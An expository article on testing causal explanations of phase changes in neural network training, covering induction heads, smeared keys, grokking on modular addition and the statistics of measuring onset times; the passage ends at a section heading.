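# Testing explanations of phase changes in neural network training by shifting when they happen

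## What a phase change is and why researchers try to move one

A phase change is an abrupt change in a neural network's behaviour and internal structure during training. A network may barely improve on a task for thousands of training steps, a stretch called a plateau, and then master it within a few hundred. Researchers often find an internal mechanism that formed at about the same time, and propose that it caused the jump. One way to test this is to alter the network or its training so that the mechanism should form earlier, later or not at all, and then see whether the jump shifts or disappears accordingly.

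Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, compared a phase change in training to ice melting. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) repeats a warning from Bahri and colleagues that deep learning runs far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so the physicists' term is only a metaphor for a qualitative change of regime. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, point out that an ability can improve suddenly while the mechanism behind it develops gradually. Phase changes matter in practice, they add, because tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one if a little more training can produce a hazardous ability.

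### Training and attention in brief

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. At each training step, a program feeds the network a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the predictions are bad) and nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the nudge. Weight decay separately shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so a weight stays large only if the nudges keep enlarging it. The strength of weight decay is written λ.

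A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A drop of 0.4 nats means the probability of the correct token has risen by a factor of about 1.5.

Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each position in the text carries a vector, and each layer reads those vectors and adds something to them. Part of a layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on every position separately. Information moves between positions only through attention heads. From the vector at each position a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores position *t* against an earlier position *t′* by multiplying the query of the one with the key of the other, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

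$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds to position *t* a mix of the values from the other positions, in proportion to these weights. In the first layer, the key at a position can reflect only the token at that position. It carries nothing about the token before it.

### Induction heads

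That restriction matters for the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given a text of the form A B … A, it raises the probability of B, whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit of two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies into each position the identity of the token just before it. The later head's key at B's position can then encode that the previous token was A, so the query from the current A matches that key, and the head copies B into the prediction. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this, because it has no earlier head to put the previous token's identity into the keys.

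In-context learning here means that a model's predictions improve as the text goes on. The in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the model uses context more. In the models that Olsson and colleagues trained, the gap was under 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had widened to roughly 0.4 nats across many model sizes, and it stayed there for the rest of training. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a small bump. The one-layer model had no bump, no induction heads and very little in-context learning.

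The changes in individual predictions also fit the explanation. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models predicted repeated names better after the phase change. They did worse on the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

### Grokking on modular addition

Grokking is generalisation to held-out data that arrives long after the network has fitted its training data. The standard example is addition modulo a prime *p*, where the network is given *a* and *b* and must output the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by *p*. In the classic analysis, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues set *p* = 113 and trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Every step used the whole training set, so each step was one epoch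 (one pass through the data). Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, but accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

The network had ended up with a solution made of sines and cosines, known as the Fourier solution. It places each number on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, let $\alpha = w_k a$ be the angle that stands for *a* and $\beta = w_k b$ the angle that stands for *b*. The embedding (the table that turns tokens into vectors) supplies the sine and cosine of both angles. The attention and MLP layers combine them by the school identities

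$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and the output weights compute, for every candidate answer *c* with its own angle $\gamma = w_k c$,

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma.$$

This is largest when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answers, which score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. But the wrong answers that score almost as high differ from frequency to frequency, so when the network adds up several waves, they reinforce one another only at the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five frequencies, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Deleting any of the five from its output made its performance much worse, while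 deleting everything else improved the loss by 70%.

Knowing the solution let them watch it form. They defined a progress measure, an internal quantity that tracks a mechanism's formation, by computing the loss with only the five key frequencies left in. Training fell into three periods:

- Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised the training pairs.
- From 1,400 to 9,400 the Fourier solution grew, with no visible effect on held-out loss.
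- From 9,400 to 14,000 weight decay cleared away the memorised solution, and the held-out loss dropped suddenly.

So the jump came after the mechanism had formed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar three-stage account for two-layer networks: they memorise first, then generalise in two stages, as loss minimisation and weight decay compete. Each neuron in these networks settles on a single frequency, which depends largely on its random starting weights, and the neurons' individual errors cancel as in a majority vote.

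It is not yet known how much of this applies to language models. Barez and colleagues note that grokking experiments differ from language-model training in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that nobody has yet shown that the quantitative conclusions transfer.

### Why appearing together is weak evidence

The matching curves are evidence that induction heads produce in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues thought a chance coincidence across so many models very unlikely, and they checked that no scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay fell in the window. But they also described how the two curves could rise together even if induction heads contributed only a little. During the window, the model might be learning to pass information from one layer to the next. Induction heads need this ability, so they would form then. Other ways of using context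 may need it too, and these would improve at the same time.

Another worry was that they had only about 15 snapshots over the whole of training for the large models, and at that resolution many events will seem simultaneous. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked three language models of the one-billion-parameter class and found that two events sometimes grouped together as a single "emergence of attention" can happen at different times. Induction circuits formed within roughly the first 0.3 to 2% of training. In two of the three models, attention sinks, which are heads that focus on the first token regardless of content, formed after 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

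The usual next step is ablation, in which researchers delete the mechanism from a finished network and see which abilities it loses. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) stresses that saying a head mediates a behaviour is a causal claim. Ablation does supply causal evidence, but only about the finished network. As Barez and colleagues argue, showing that the final model needs its induction heads does not show that their formation caused the ability to develop. The induction circuit can also change after it forms. Xu found that the heads in it when it first forms and the heads in it at the end of training overlap by only about a third.

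### The logic of the timing test

A timing test intervenes on formation itself. The argument is a chain:

1. The mechanism needs some ingredient X in order to form.
2. A change to the architecture or the optimisation makes X easier (or harder) to come by.
3. The mechanism should therefore form earlier (or later).
4. If the mechanism produces the ability, the ability should move with it, in the same direction.

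For induction heads, X is a key that carries information about the preceding token. Smeared keys, which mix each key with the one before it, supply X directly. The test is informative because the common-cause explanation predicts a different result. If learning to connect layers caused both changes, then supplying X without that connection should make induction heads form early but leave the rest of in-context learning at its original time. Olsson and colleagues also predicted that if induction heads are one of several major contributors, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the original time.

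Each link needs its own check. An experimenter who measures only the ability cannot know whether the mechanism formed at a different time. The last link can fail even when the mechanism is necessary, if something else the ability needs is still missing when the mechanism forms. Grokking is a likely example. In Nanda and colleagues' account, held-out accuracy does not jump until the clean-up, so speeding up only the growth of the Fourier solution might not make the jump come any earlier.

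A single correct prediction of whether a phase change will move earlier or later is also weak evidence for an explanation, because a guess would be right half the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, requires a theory of phase changes to predict both the time of the visible jump and the curve of hidden progress before it. Nanda and colleagues conceded that they had no general way to predict when a phase change would happen.

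### Three readings of a successful shift

If the mechanism and the ability both move as predicted, the experimenter hopes to conclude that the mechanism was the bottleneck. On this explanation, the other parts were ready or quick to learn, and the plateau lasted until the mechanism formed. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) gave small transformers the attention pattern of a fully trained network, and the plateau almost disappeared. When they supplied the fully trained MLP or embeddings instead, the plateau remained. This contrast makes the bottleneck explanation believable here, because it shows that a head start on just any component would not have removed the plateau.

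A change may also speed up training as a whole. The mechanism and the ability will then both appear earlier, as predicted, whether or not they are linked. Researchers can detect this by checking whether milestones unrelated to the mechanism also come earlier.

The remaining possibility is that the altered network acquires the ability by a different mechanism, in which case the ability's early arrival is no evidence about the original mechanism. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) cites a 2023 result by Zhong and colleagues, who found that changes to architecture and initialisation can lead networks to learn qualitatively different algorithms for the same modular addition task. Accuracy curves will not reveal such a switch, so researchers have to examine the altered network's internals to check for it.

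The three readings can also be true together, since many changes are fat-handed, meaning that they affect the outcome through several routes. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, which can be solved exactly, the length of the plateau depends on the starting weights, the strength of the signal in the data, the weight decay and the ratio of input dimensions to samples. Shortening the plateau by changing one of these does not establish what role the others play.

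### "Whether" tests and "when" tests

Some experiments make a transition possible where it was impossible, or the reverse ("whether" tests). Others make the transition happen earlier or later ("when" tests), and these fail in different ways from "whether" tests.

The plain one-layer transformer is a crude test of whether the transition happens at all, since it cannot form induction heads and acquires hardly any in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues rated this as weak evidence by itself, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones "in all sorts of ways". A better test changes only what prevents the one-layer model from forming induction heads. If the transition then appears, a general speed-up is a poor explanation, because the original model had no transition to speed up. The modified model may still have reached the transition by a different route.

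It is hard to show that a phase change is impossible without a particular condition. A network that has not generalised by epoch 40,000 might do so by epoch 80,000, and a condition that seems necessary in one setting may not be in another. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation. In Gning and Dohmatob's model, grokking happens without any weight decay, and too much weight decay prevents the network from ever reaching the target accuracy.

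In a "when" test, both networks eventually go through the phase change, so the experimenter can compare the finished mechanisms and test whether a larger intervention shifts the transition further. However, a general speed-up in training becomes a serious alternative explanation, and the result depends on how the experimenter defines the start of the transition.

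## Measuring how far a transition has moved

To report that a phase change happened earlier, an experimenter must choose a quantity to track, a rule for deciding when that quantity has changed, a unit of training time, and a way to treat runs in which the phase change never happened. These choices affect the size of the measured shift, and the choice of time unit can reverse its direction.

### Marking the onset

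The simplest rule defines the onset time as the first step at which some measure crosses a chosen threshold. For grokking, the measure is usually held-out accuracy. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) sets the threshold at 90%, while *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) requires more than 95%. These thresholds give almost the same onset time if accuracy rises from near zero to near 100% within a few hundred steps, but they can give quite different times if it rises slowly.

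For induction heads, researchers can also track the mechanism itself, using the prefix-matching score that Olsson and colleagues introduced. They feed the model a random string of *n* tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, an induction head should attend to whatever followed that token in the first copy. The score is the average attention weight on those positions:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} A_{i,\,i-n+1}$$

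The string is random so that the model cannot get by on its knowledge of which words usually go together.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tracked the best head's prefix-matching score and three other measures. One was the head's direct contribution to the output for the correct token. The other two were the whole model's accuracy (how often it ranked the correct token first) and the average rank it gave that token among the 50,257 in its vocabulary. They fitted three straight segments to each curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final levelling-off, instead of setting a threshold. The onset is the first knot, where the flat segment meets the steep one.

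The estimated shift in onset depended heavily on the measure used. Aoyama and colleagues estimated how the onset varies with batch size, the number of sequences in each update of the weights. Their fits imply that with a batch 32 times as large, the onset comes 3.6 times earlier in updates by the prefix-matching score, 5.4 times earlier by mean rank and 7.8 times earlier by accuracy. Accuracy lags because a model can move the correct token from last place to second without becoming more accurate. With a batch of 512, accuracy wrongly suggested that the model had not learned the task at all, although the mean rank improved abruptly.

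### A later start or a slower rise

A threshold cannot distinguish a transition that starts later from one that proceeds more slowly. Suppose a score stays at zero until step 1,000 and then climbs by 0.1 every 100 steps. It crosses 0.5 at step 1,500. If the climb is half as steep, it crosses at step 2,000, so the measured delay is 500 steps even though the climb began at the same step. Aoyama and colleagues call a change in the starting point "shifting" and a change in steepness "slanting". The difference matters for a timing test because supplying an ingredient that the mechanism needed but lacked should move the start.

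An experiment on repetition by Aoyama and colleagues shows why one should measure both the onset of a transition and its steepness. An induction head is useful only if pairs of adjacent tokens recur, so more repetition in the training text might make induction heads form sooner. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of text chunks that contained a repeated pair, keeping batch and context size fixed. With more repetition the score climbed more steeply (rank correlation 0.93, p = 0.002), but the onset did not move significantly (−0.64, p = 0.12). The second correlation is still sizeable and points towards an earlier onset, and the experiment had too few configurations to rule out a modest shift. With repeats in only 30% of chunks, induction heads did not form.

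Batch size moved the onset but produced no clear trend in the slope. Context size, the maximum length of text the model reads at once, changed both.

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) found that repetition did speed up learning in a synthetic recall task. Small transformers learned the task up to four times sooner when the item they had to look up appeared several times in the context. The two results are hard to compare because Zucchet and colleagues changed how often the relevant item appeared, not how many texts contained any repeat, and they marked the onset at 5% accuracy. That threshold is close to the start of the rise, but the time taken to reach it still depends on both when the rise starts and how steep it is.

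### Jumps that accuracy hides

Sometimes the accuracy curve has no visible jump. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on a task that a model cannot solve by copying. Each sequence held four example items with their labels, followed by a query item. Three assignments of labels to items were possible, and the query item might not appear among the examples, so the model had to infer from them which assignment applied.

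With one attention head per layer, accuracy levelled off at 30–40%, then at about 75%, and then reached 100%. The attention patterns changed at each jump. The first solution did not use the examples, the second used only their labels, and the third joined each label to its item. Minegishi and colleagues separated the phases by looking for points where accuracy rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in 100 steps.

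With two heads per layer, accuracy climbed smoothly, without separate phases, but the attention patterns in one head still changed abruptly. The other head continued to implement the solution that ignores the examples, so the model used two strategies in parallel and the accuracy curve combined their effects. Someone who added heads and measured only accuracy would conclude that the phase change had disappeared. The experiment shows that the circuit still forms abruptly, but it does not establish that it forms at the same step as in the one-head model.

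### Updates and tokens as clocks

Training time can be measured in updates or in tokens processed. If an intervention leaves batch and context size unchanged, as smeared keys do, the two measures are proportional and it doesn't matter which is used. If the intervention changes batch or context size, the transition can come earlier by one measure and later by the other.

Aoyama and colleagues measured this in language models that they trained from scratch on a billion tokens of web text. Their main series used two-layer models with 50 million parameters. They varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences at a context size of 1,024 tokens, and the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens at a batch size of 16. They also trained models of 125 million and 350 million parameters and analysed six public models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion. At contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the prefix-matching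 score never rose above what chance could produce. (Chance is high there: with four tokens to attend to, each gets a quarter of the attention on average.) To the remaining 35 models they fitted

$$U = \frac{T}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad T = e^{13.26} \approx 574{,}000$$

where *U* is the number of updates before the onset, *B* the batch size and *C* the context size. The onset is the first knot in the prefix-matching score. Model size made no detectable difference. Since each update processes *BC* tokens, the number of tokens before the onset is

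$$N = UBC = T\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}.$$

For a context of 1,024 tokens, the law gives:

| Batch size | Tokens per update | Onset in updates | Onset in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16,384 | about 2,800 | about 46 million |
| 512 | 524,288 | about 780 | about 407 million |

With the larger batch, the transition comes 3.6 times earlier in updates but almost 9 times later in tokens, because each update uses more tokens. The exponent on *B* in the first formula would be 1 if only the amount of data mattered, since every batch size would then reach the onset after the same number of tokens, and 0 if only the number of updates mattered. The fitted exponent is 0.37, so an update with a larger batch makes more progress toward the onset, but the increase is less than proportional to the batch size.

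Predicted and observed onsets in tokens correlate at r = 0.986. This correlation overstates how well the law fits, because both quantities contain the factor *BC*, which varies about 4,000-fold across the models. A stricter test is to fit the law on four fifths of the models and predict the onset in updates for the rest. The law then explained 77% to 93% of the variation, which is still a good result for a formula with three constants. The claim about model size has less support above 350 million parameters, where all the models come from the Pythia family and share one batch size and one context size.

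The law also seems to overstate the benefit of very large batches. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with two further random seeds. Between batch sizes of 128 and 512, the average onset fell only from about 970 to about 810 updates, a drop of 16%, whereas the law implies 40%. Part of this gap may be measurement error, because beyond 100 million tokens they saved a snapshot only every 100 million tokens, or about every 190 updates at a batch size of 512. But one would also expect the benefit to level off once a batch is large enough to give a nearly exact gradient.

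### Longer contexts: a disagreement between theory and experiment

According to this law, doubling the context size cuts the number of updates before the onset by about 35%. By contrast, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical proof that longer contexts make induction heads form later.

Their model reads *N* pairs of an item and a label, then a query item, and must output the label that belongs to it. All weights start at zero. In experiments, three numbers account for the induction head:

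- α controls how strongly each label attends to the item just before it.
- β controls how strongly the query attends to the label whose item matches.
- γ controls how strongly the model copies the attended label into its output.

Muşat and colleagues count each number as having emerged when it passes 1/2. For a version of the model in which only these three can change, they prove that γ emerges first, then β, then α, at times

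$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2)$$

Here Θ(*N*²) means that, for large *N*, the time stays between two constant multiples of *N*². Doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples this time.

The square comes from multiplying two weak signals. Untrained attention spreads evenly over the context, so the correct label makes up only about 1/(2*N*) of what the output layer receives. The gradient on γ is therefore of order 1/*N*, and γ takes a time of order *N* to grow. The gradient on β depends on the trace of its item that the correct label carries. The untrained first layer gives that item a share of only about 1/(2*N*), and the label itself still has a share of about 1/(2*N*) in the second layer, so the gradient on β is of order 1/*N*². Once β and γ are in place, the gradient on α becomes much stronger and the circuit is soon complete.

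Both the idealised mathematics and experiments support the result. Zucchet and colleagues trained ordinary small transformers on their recall task and found that the plateau lengthened in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25.

In tokens, longer contexts also delay the onset under the law of Aoyama and colleagues, by about 30% for each doubling. This agrees in direction with the result of Muşat and colleagues, but the comparison mixes two clocks. The proof of Muşat and colleagues measures time with the continuous version of counting updates, where each update uses the exact average gradient over all possible data. Converting that time to tokens at a fixed batch size would make the delay grow roughly as *N*³, because every sequence gets longer too, so the gap between the exponents would remain about as wide as before.

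Another way to take the clock out of the comparison is to hold the number of tokens per update constant. The law then becomes

$$U = \frac{T}{(BC)^{0.37}\,C^{0.25}}$$

so a context four times as long, with a batch a quarter of the size, brings the onset about 30% earlier on both clocks. This advantage depends on the measure. If one uses the fit for mean rank, the exponents on batch and context size are nearly equal (0.49 and 0.47) and it vanishes. Neither fit shows anything like a quadratic delay.

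The difference in task is a better explanation. Muşat and colleagues train their model on one prediction per sequence, the label of the query, so extra pairs add distractors but no predictions to learn from. A language model learns from a prediction at every position, so a longer context gives it more predictions per update, and in natural text also more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues argue that in their setting these benefits outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right token, and that recall tasks isolate the difficulty. They suspect that the difficulty outweighs the benefits once contexts are long enough, because some of their models with very long contexts seemed to form induction heads later again, but they call this only a plausible account.

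In Minegishi and colleagues' task, a longer context helped, and with 16 or more examples the model reached perfect accuracy in a single jump. Extra examples in that task give more evidence about which label assignment applies, whereas in a recall task they are mostly irrelevant. Longer contexts can therefore either delay or hasten induction heads, depending on what the additional tokens contribute. One could test this directly by training a language model on a fixed number of predictions per sequence and varying only the length of the context before them.

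### Random seeds and runs that never finish

Two runs of the same setup will differ in onset because they start from different random weights. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six configurations with three seeds each. The standard deviation across seeds was about 2% to 16% of the onset time, far less than the 3.6-fold shift from changing the batch size. Grokking varies more. Hampton and colleagues trained an unmodified two-layer transformer 25 times and found a mean onset of 18,368 epochs with a standard deviation of 5,303.

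Comparing matched runs can reduce this noise. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, each altered run shares its starting weights and data split with an unaltered one, and the two are identical until the intervention. The number of seeds still matters. The bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty, repeatedly resamples the observed runs with replacement. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) notes that three seeds allow only ten distinct resamples, and that three or four seeds are too few to check properly whether the results follow a normal distribution.

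Censored runs, which end before their transition occurs, are a harder problem. Hampton and colleagues trained an unmodified one-layer transformer 25 times, for 50,000 epochs each, and only 8 runs passed 95% accuracy. Those 8 took 37,350 epochs on average, which underestimates the mean for all 25 because it leaves out the slowest runs. Hampton and colleagues therefore also report a restricted mean of 45,952 epochs, which counts each unfinished run as 50,000. The true mean must be higher still, because the unfinished runs needed more than 50,000 epochs.

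Leaving out failures can change which setup looks faster. In one modified configuration, nine of ten runs grokked, after 911 epochs on average. In another, all ten did, after 1,240. The first looks faster if one ignores its failed run, but its restricted mean is 5,820 epochs. However, the restricted mean depends on how long the experiment lasts. The one failure supplies 5,000 of the 5,820 epochs, and if the experiment had gone on for 100,000 epochs and that run had still not grokked, the restricted mean would have been 10,820.

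The median is less sensitive to the length of the experiment, as long as more than half of the runs finish. It counts a failed run as a slow one, and exactly how slow doesn't matter. For the group in which 8 of 25 runs finished, the median is known only to exceed 50,000 epochs. Survival methods, which medical statisticians developed for studies that end while some patients are still alive, use more of the information. A survival curve plots the share of runs that have not yet made the transition at each point in training. If runs stopped at different times, the Kaplan–Meier method counts each one only up to the point where it ended. The curves show whether a change made every run faster or mainly reduced the number of failures.

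Statistical methods help little if no run in the comparison group went through the transition before the experiment ended. The restricted mean time to transition then equals the length of the experiment, so the apparent speed-up depends on when the experimenter stopped. Stopping too early can also make it look as if an intervention prevented the transition when it only delayed it, as happened with a clamp on the weight norm.

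Finally, a network can cross the threshold and later fall back. Hampton and colleagues checked accuracy every 200 epochs, so they could not resolve smaller differences between fast configurations, but they kept checking after the first crossing. Of their 25 unmodified two-layer networks, 22 later dropped to 95% or below at least once, though 23 were above it at the end. A modified architecture first crossed the threshold much earlier, after 1,608 epochs on average. Only 7 of its 25 runs later dropped back, but 20 finished above the threshold. Defining onset as the start of lasting success would change or eliminate the onset times of 29 of these 50 runs.

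## Induction heads: smeared keys and the number of layers

Once experimenters can measure an onset, they need to shift it without changing much else. Olsson and colleagues tried this with induction heads. They changed one step of the attention computation so that a single layer could do what normally takes two, then checked whether in-context learning shifted along with the induction heads. The logic of the test depends on what the second layer normally does.

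### Why an ordinary induction head needs two layers

Consider two texts of five tokens that end in the same token:

- A B C D A, where the earlier A was followed by B
- C B A D A, where the earlier A was followed by D

At the last A, an induction head should attend mainly to B in the first text and mainly to D in the second. But a head in the first layer computes B's score only from the query at the last A and the key at B. The query is the same in both texts, and so is the key, because B is the second token in both. D's score is also the same in both texts, because D is the fourth token in both. A head that scores B above D in the first text will therefore do so in the second, where D should score higher.

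A second layer removes the obstacle. Once a first-layer head has copied the preceding token into each position's vector, the vector at B records an A in the first text and a C in the second. The keys at B therefore differ between the texts, and the later head can attend to B in one text and D in the other.

Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different circuit, which also takes two layers, in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A first head attends from the current A to the earlier A and copies the earlier A's position into the current A's vector. A later head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The models in the smeared-key experiment could not use this circuit because they do not add positions to the vectors that pass between layers.

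### How one layer manages with smeared keys

If this account is right, the second layer matters for induction only because the key has to reflect both the attended token and the one before it. Olsson and colleagues supplied that directly. In a smeared-key model, each head has one extra trainable number α, and the model replaces every key with a mixture:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

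Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first token has no predecessor, so it keeps its own key. Queries and values do not change.

Suppose the text is X A B C A, and a head's query for A scores 10 against the key of A and 0 against the key of any other token. Writing *g* for σ(α), the scores from the last A are:

| Attended token | Smeared key | Score | With *g* = 1 | With *g* = 0.1 |
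|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | $k_X$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | $g k_A + (1-g) k_X$ | 10*g* | 10 | 1 |
| B | $g k_B + (1-g) k_A$ | 10(1 − *g*) | 0 | 9 |
| C | $g k_C + (1-g) k_B$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A (last) | $g k_A + (1-g) k_C$ | 10*g* | 10 | 1 |

With *g* = 1 this is an ordinary head, which splits its attention between the two As and almost ignores B. With *g* = 0.5 the two As and B receive equal attention. With *g* = 0.1, B receives 99.9% of the attention after the softmax. The value at B is not smeared, so the head copies B into the prediction. Training therefore only has to lower α enough for one layer to do what otherwise takes two.

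This head matches on a single preceding token, but trained induction heads do somewhat more. In a replication published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the induction head's attention in a two-layer model with a simple rule that attends to the first token and to exact A B … A matches. This recovered about 65% of the loss that deleting the head would cause. Adding matches on two tokens, A B C … A B, recovered another 10%. A one-layer smeared-key model cannot easily match on two tokens because its queries carry only the current token, so it should gain a little less in-context learning than an ordinary two-layer model.

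### What happened to the phase change

The models had 12 attention heads per layer, vectors of length 768 and a context of 8,192 tokens. Each smeared-key model had an ordinary control of the same depth, trained on the same data in the same order. Each model trained on about 10 billion tokens. Ordinary small models with two or more layers go through the phase change at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the 2.5 to 5 billion that Olsson and colleagues give for the phase change in general.

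The ordinary one-layer model never went through the transition, but the one-layer smeared-key model did. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than its control.

The one-layer result is strong evidence against the common-cause explanation, in which learning to connect layers causes both changes. A one-layer model has no layers to connect, but its in-context learning still improved abruptly once smeared keys made induction possible.

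The evidence on timing is weaker. The paper shows the shift in curves but does not state its size. It reports that the transition came earlier in "two-layer and larger models", but the smeared-key series has only one run each of a one-layer and a two-layer model. The claim about timing therefore rests on a single pair of two-layer runs. In the runs that Aoyama and colleagues repeated, changing only the random seed moved the onset by 2% to 16%, so one pair could establish a large shift but not a small one.

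The learning-rate schedule also makes the size of the shift harder to interpret. For the small models, the learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and this warm-up overlaps the phase change. Weight updates are smaller early in the warm-up, so a lead of 500 million tokens there represents less training than the same lead later. The warm-up cannot explain why the smeared-key model changed first, because the control followed the same schedule.

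Olsson and colleagues graded this evidence "medium" for small models, with or without MLPs, and "weak" for large ones, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it. They think the experiment suggests that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. Larger models might have other mechanisms too, and the mechanism might change later in training.

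### How firm is the one-layer limit?

Removing a layer is a "whether" test, so its value depends on how sure one can be that a single layer really rules out induction. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a one-layer transformer can solve the task on every text of *n* tokens only if

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the length of the vectors and *p* the number of bits of precision. Ω(*n*) means at least some constant multiple of *n*. With two layers, *h* and *m* can stay constant as the text gets longer, and *p* needs to grow only like the logarithm of *n*.

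The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message between two people:

1. The text consists of *k* pairs of tokens followed by a question mark. Alice knows the second token of every pair, which is 0 or 1. Bob knows the first tokens, which are all 0 except for a single question mark.
2. At the final question mark, the correct output is the token that followed Bob's question mark, which is one of Alice's.
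3. In a one-layer model, the keys and values of Alice's tokens do not depend on Bob's. She can therefore sum up their whole effect on a head in one weighted average and one total weight. For all the heads together this takes a constant multiple of *hmp* bits.
4. Bob adds the effect of his own tokens and computes the output, which tells him Alice's token.
5. Alice does not know which pair Bob marked, so her message has to be good enough to recover any of her *k* bits. It must therefore be at least *k* bits long, and *k* is about half of *n*.

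Step 3 of the proof fails with smeared keys. The key of each of Alice's tokens would depend on Bob's token just before it, so she could not compute her summary alone.

However, the theorem does not explain why the one-layer model of Olsson and colleagues failed. With 12 heads, vectors of length 768 and 16 bits of precision, *hmp* is about 147,000. A text of 8,192 tokens requires a message of only about 4,000 bits, or about 65,000 if each of Alice's tokens can be any of the 65,536 in the model's vocabulary, so the model was big enough to satisfy the bound. It may have failed because one layer of that kind cannot express induction for some other reason, or because training did not find a solution that exists. Theory has not yet explained the failure. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that such bounds allow more heads, dimension or precision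 to make up for less of the others, and do not show that a given number of heads fails regardless of dimension and precision.

Experiments also show that the limit depends on size. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small transformers to recall tokens from sequences of length 500. A two-layer model succeeded with vectors of length 16, while a one-layer model needed a length of at least 128. A one-layer model can gather most of the context into one position, where the MLP computes which token followed which, but this requires much longer vectors. On a similar task with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, found that a one-layer model struggled even with vectors of length 1,024. Induction is therefore not strictly impossible with one layer, but it requires longer vectors and is hard to learn.

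Two layers are enough for much more than basic induction. An induction head of order *k* matches the last *k* tokens against earlier text, instead of only the last one. Ekbote and colleagues proved in *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) that two layers with one head each can represent such a head for any *k*. In their construction, the first head writes into each position a weighted sum of the *k* tokens before it, with weights in the proportions 3, 9, 27 and so on, so that the order of the tokens can be recovered from the sum. The MLP uses this sum to compute the same kind of sum for the *k* tokens that end at the current position. The second head then attends to positions where the sum for the preceding *k* tokens matches the sum for the last *k* tokens of the text.

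This construction needs the MLP. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an additional assumption, that two attention-only layers with one head each cannot represent induction heads of order four or higher. The construction also shows only that a circuit can exist, and training may not find it. Ekbote and colleagues have a result about learning only for *k* = 1, in a simplified model where most components are close to ideal from the start.

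These theorems predict a large change between one layer and two, but no comparable change between two and three. This matches the results of Olsson and colleagues, in which every ordinary model with at least two layers went through the phase change.

### What else goes missing with the layer

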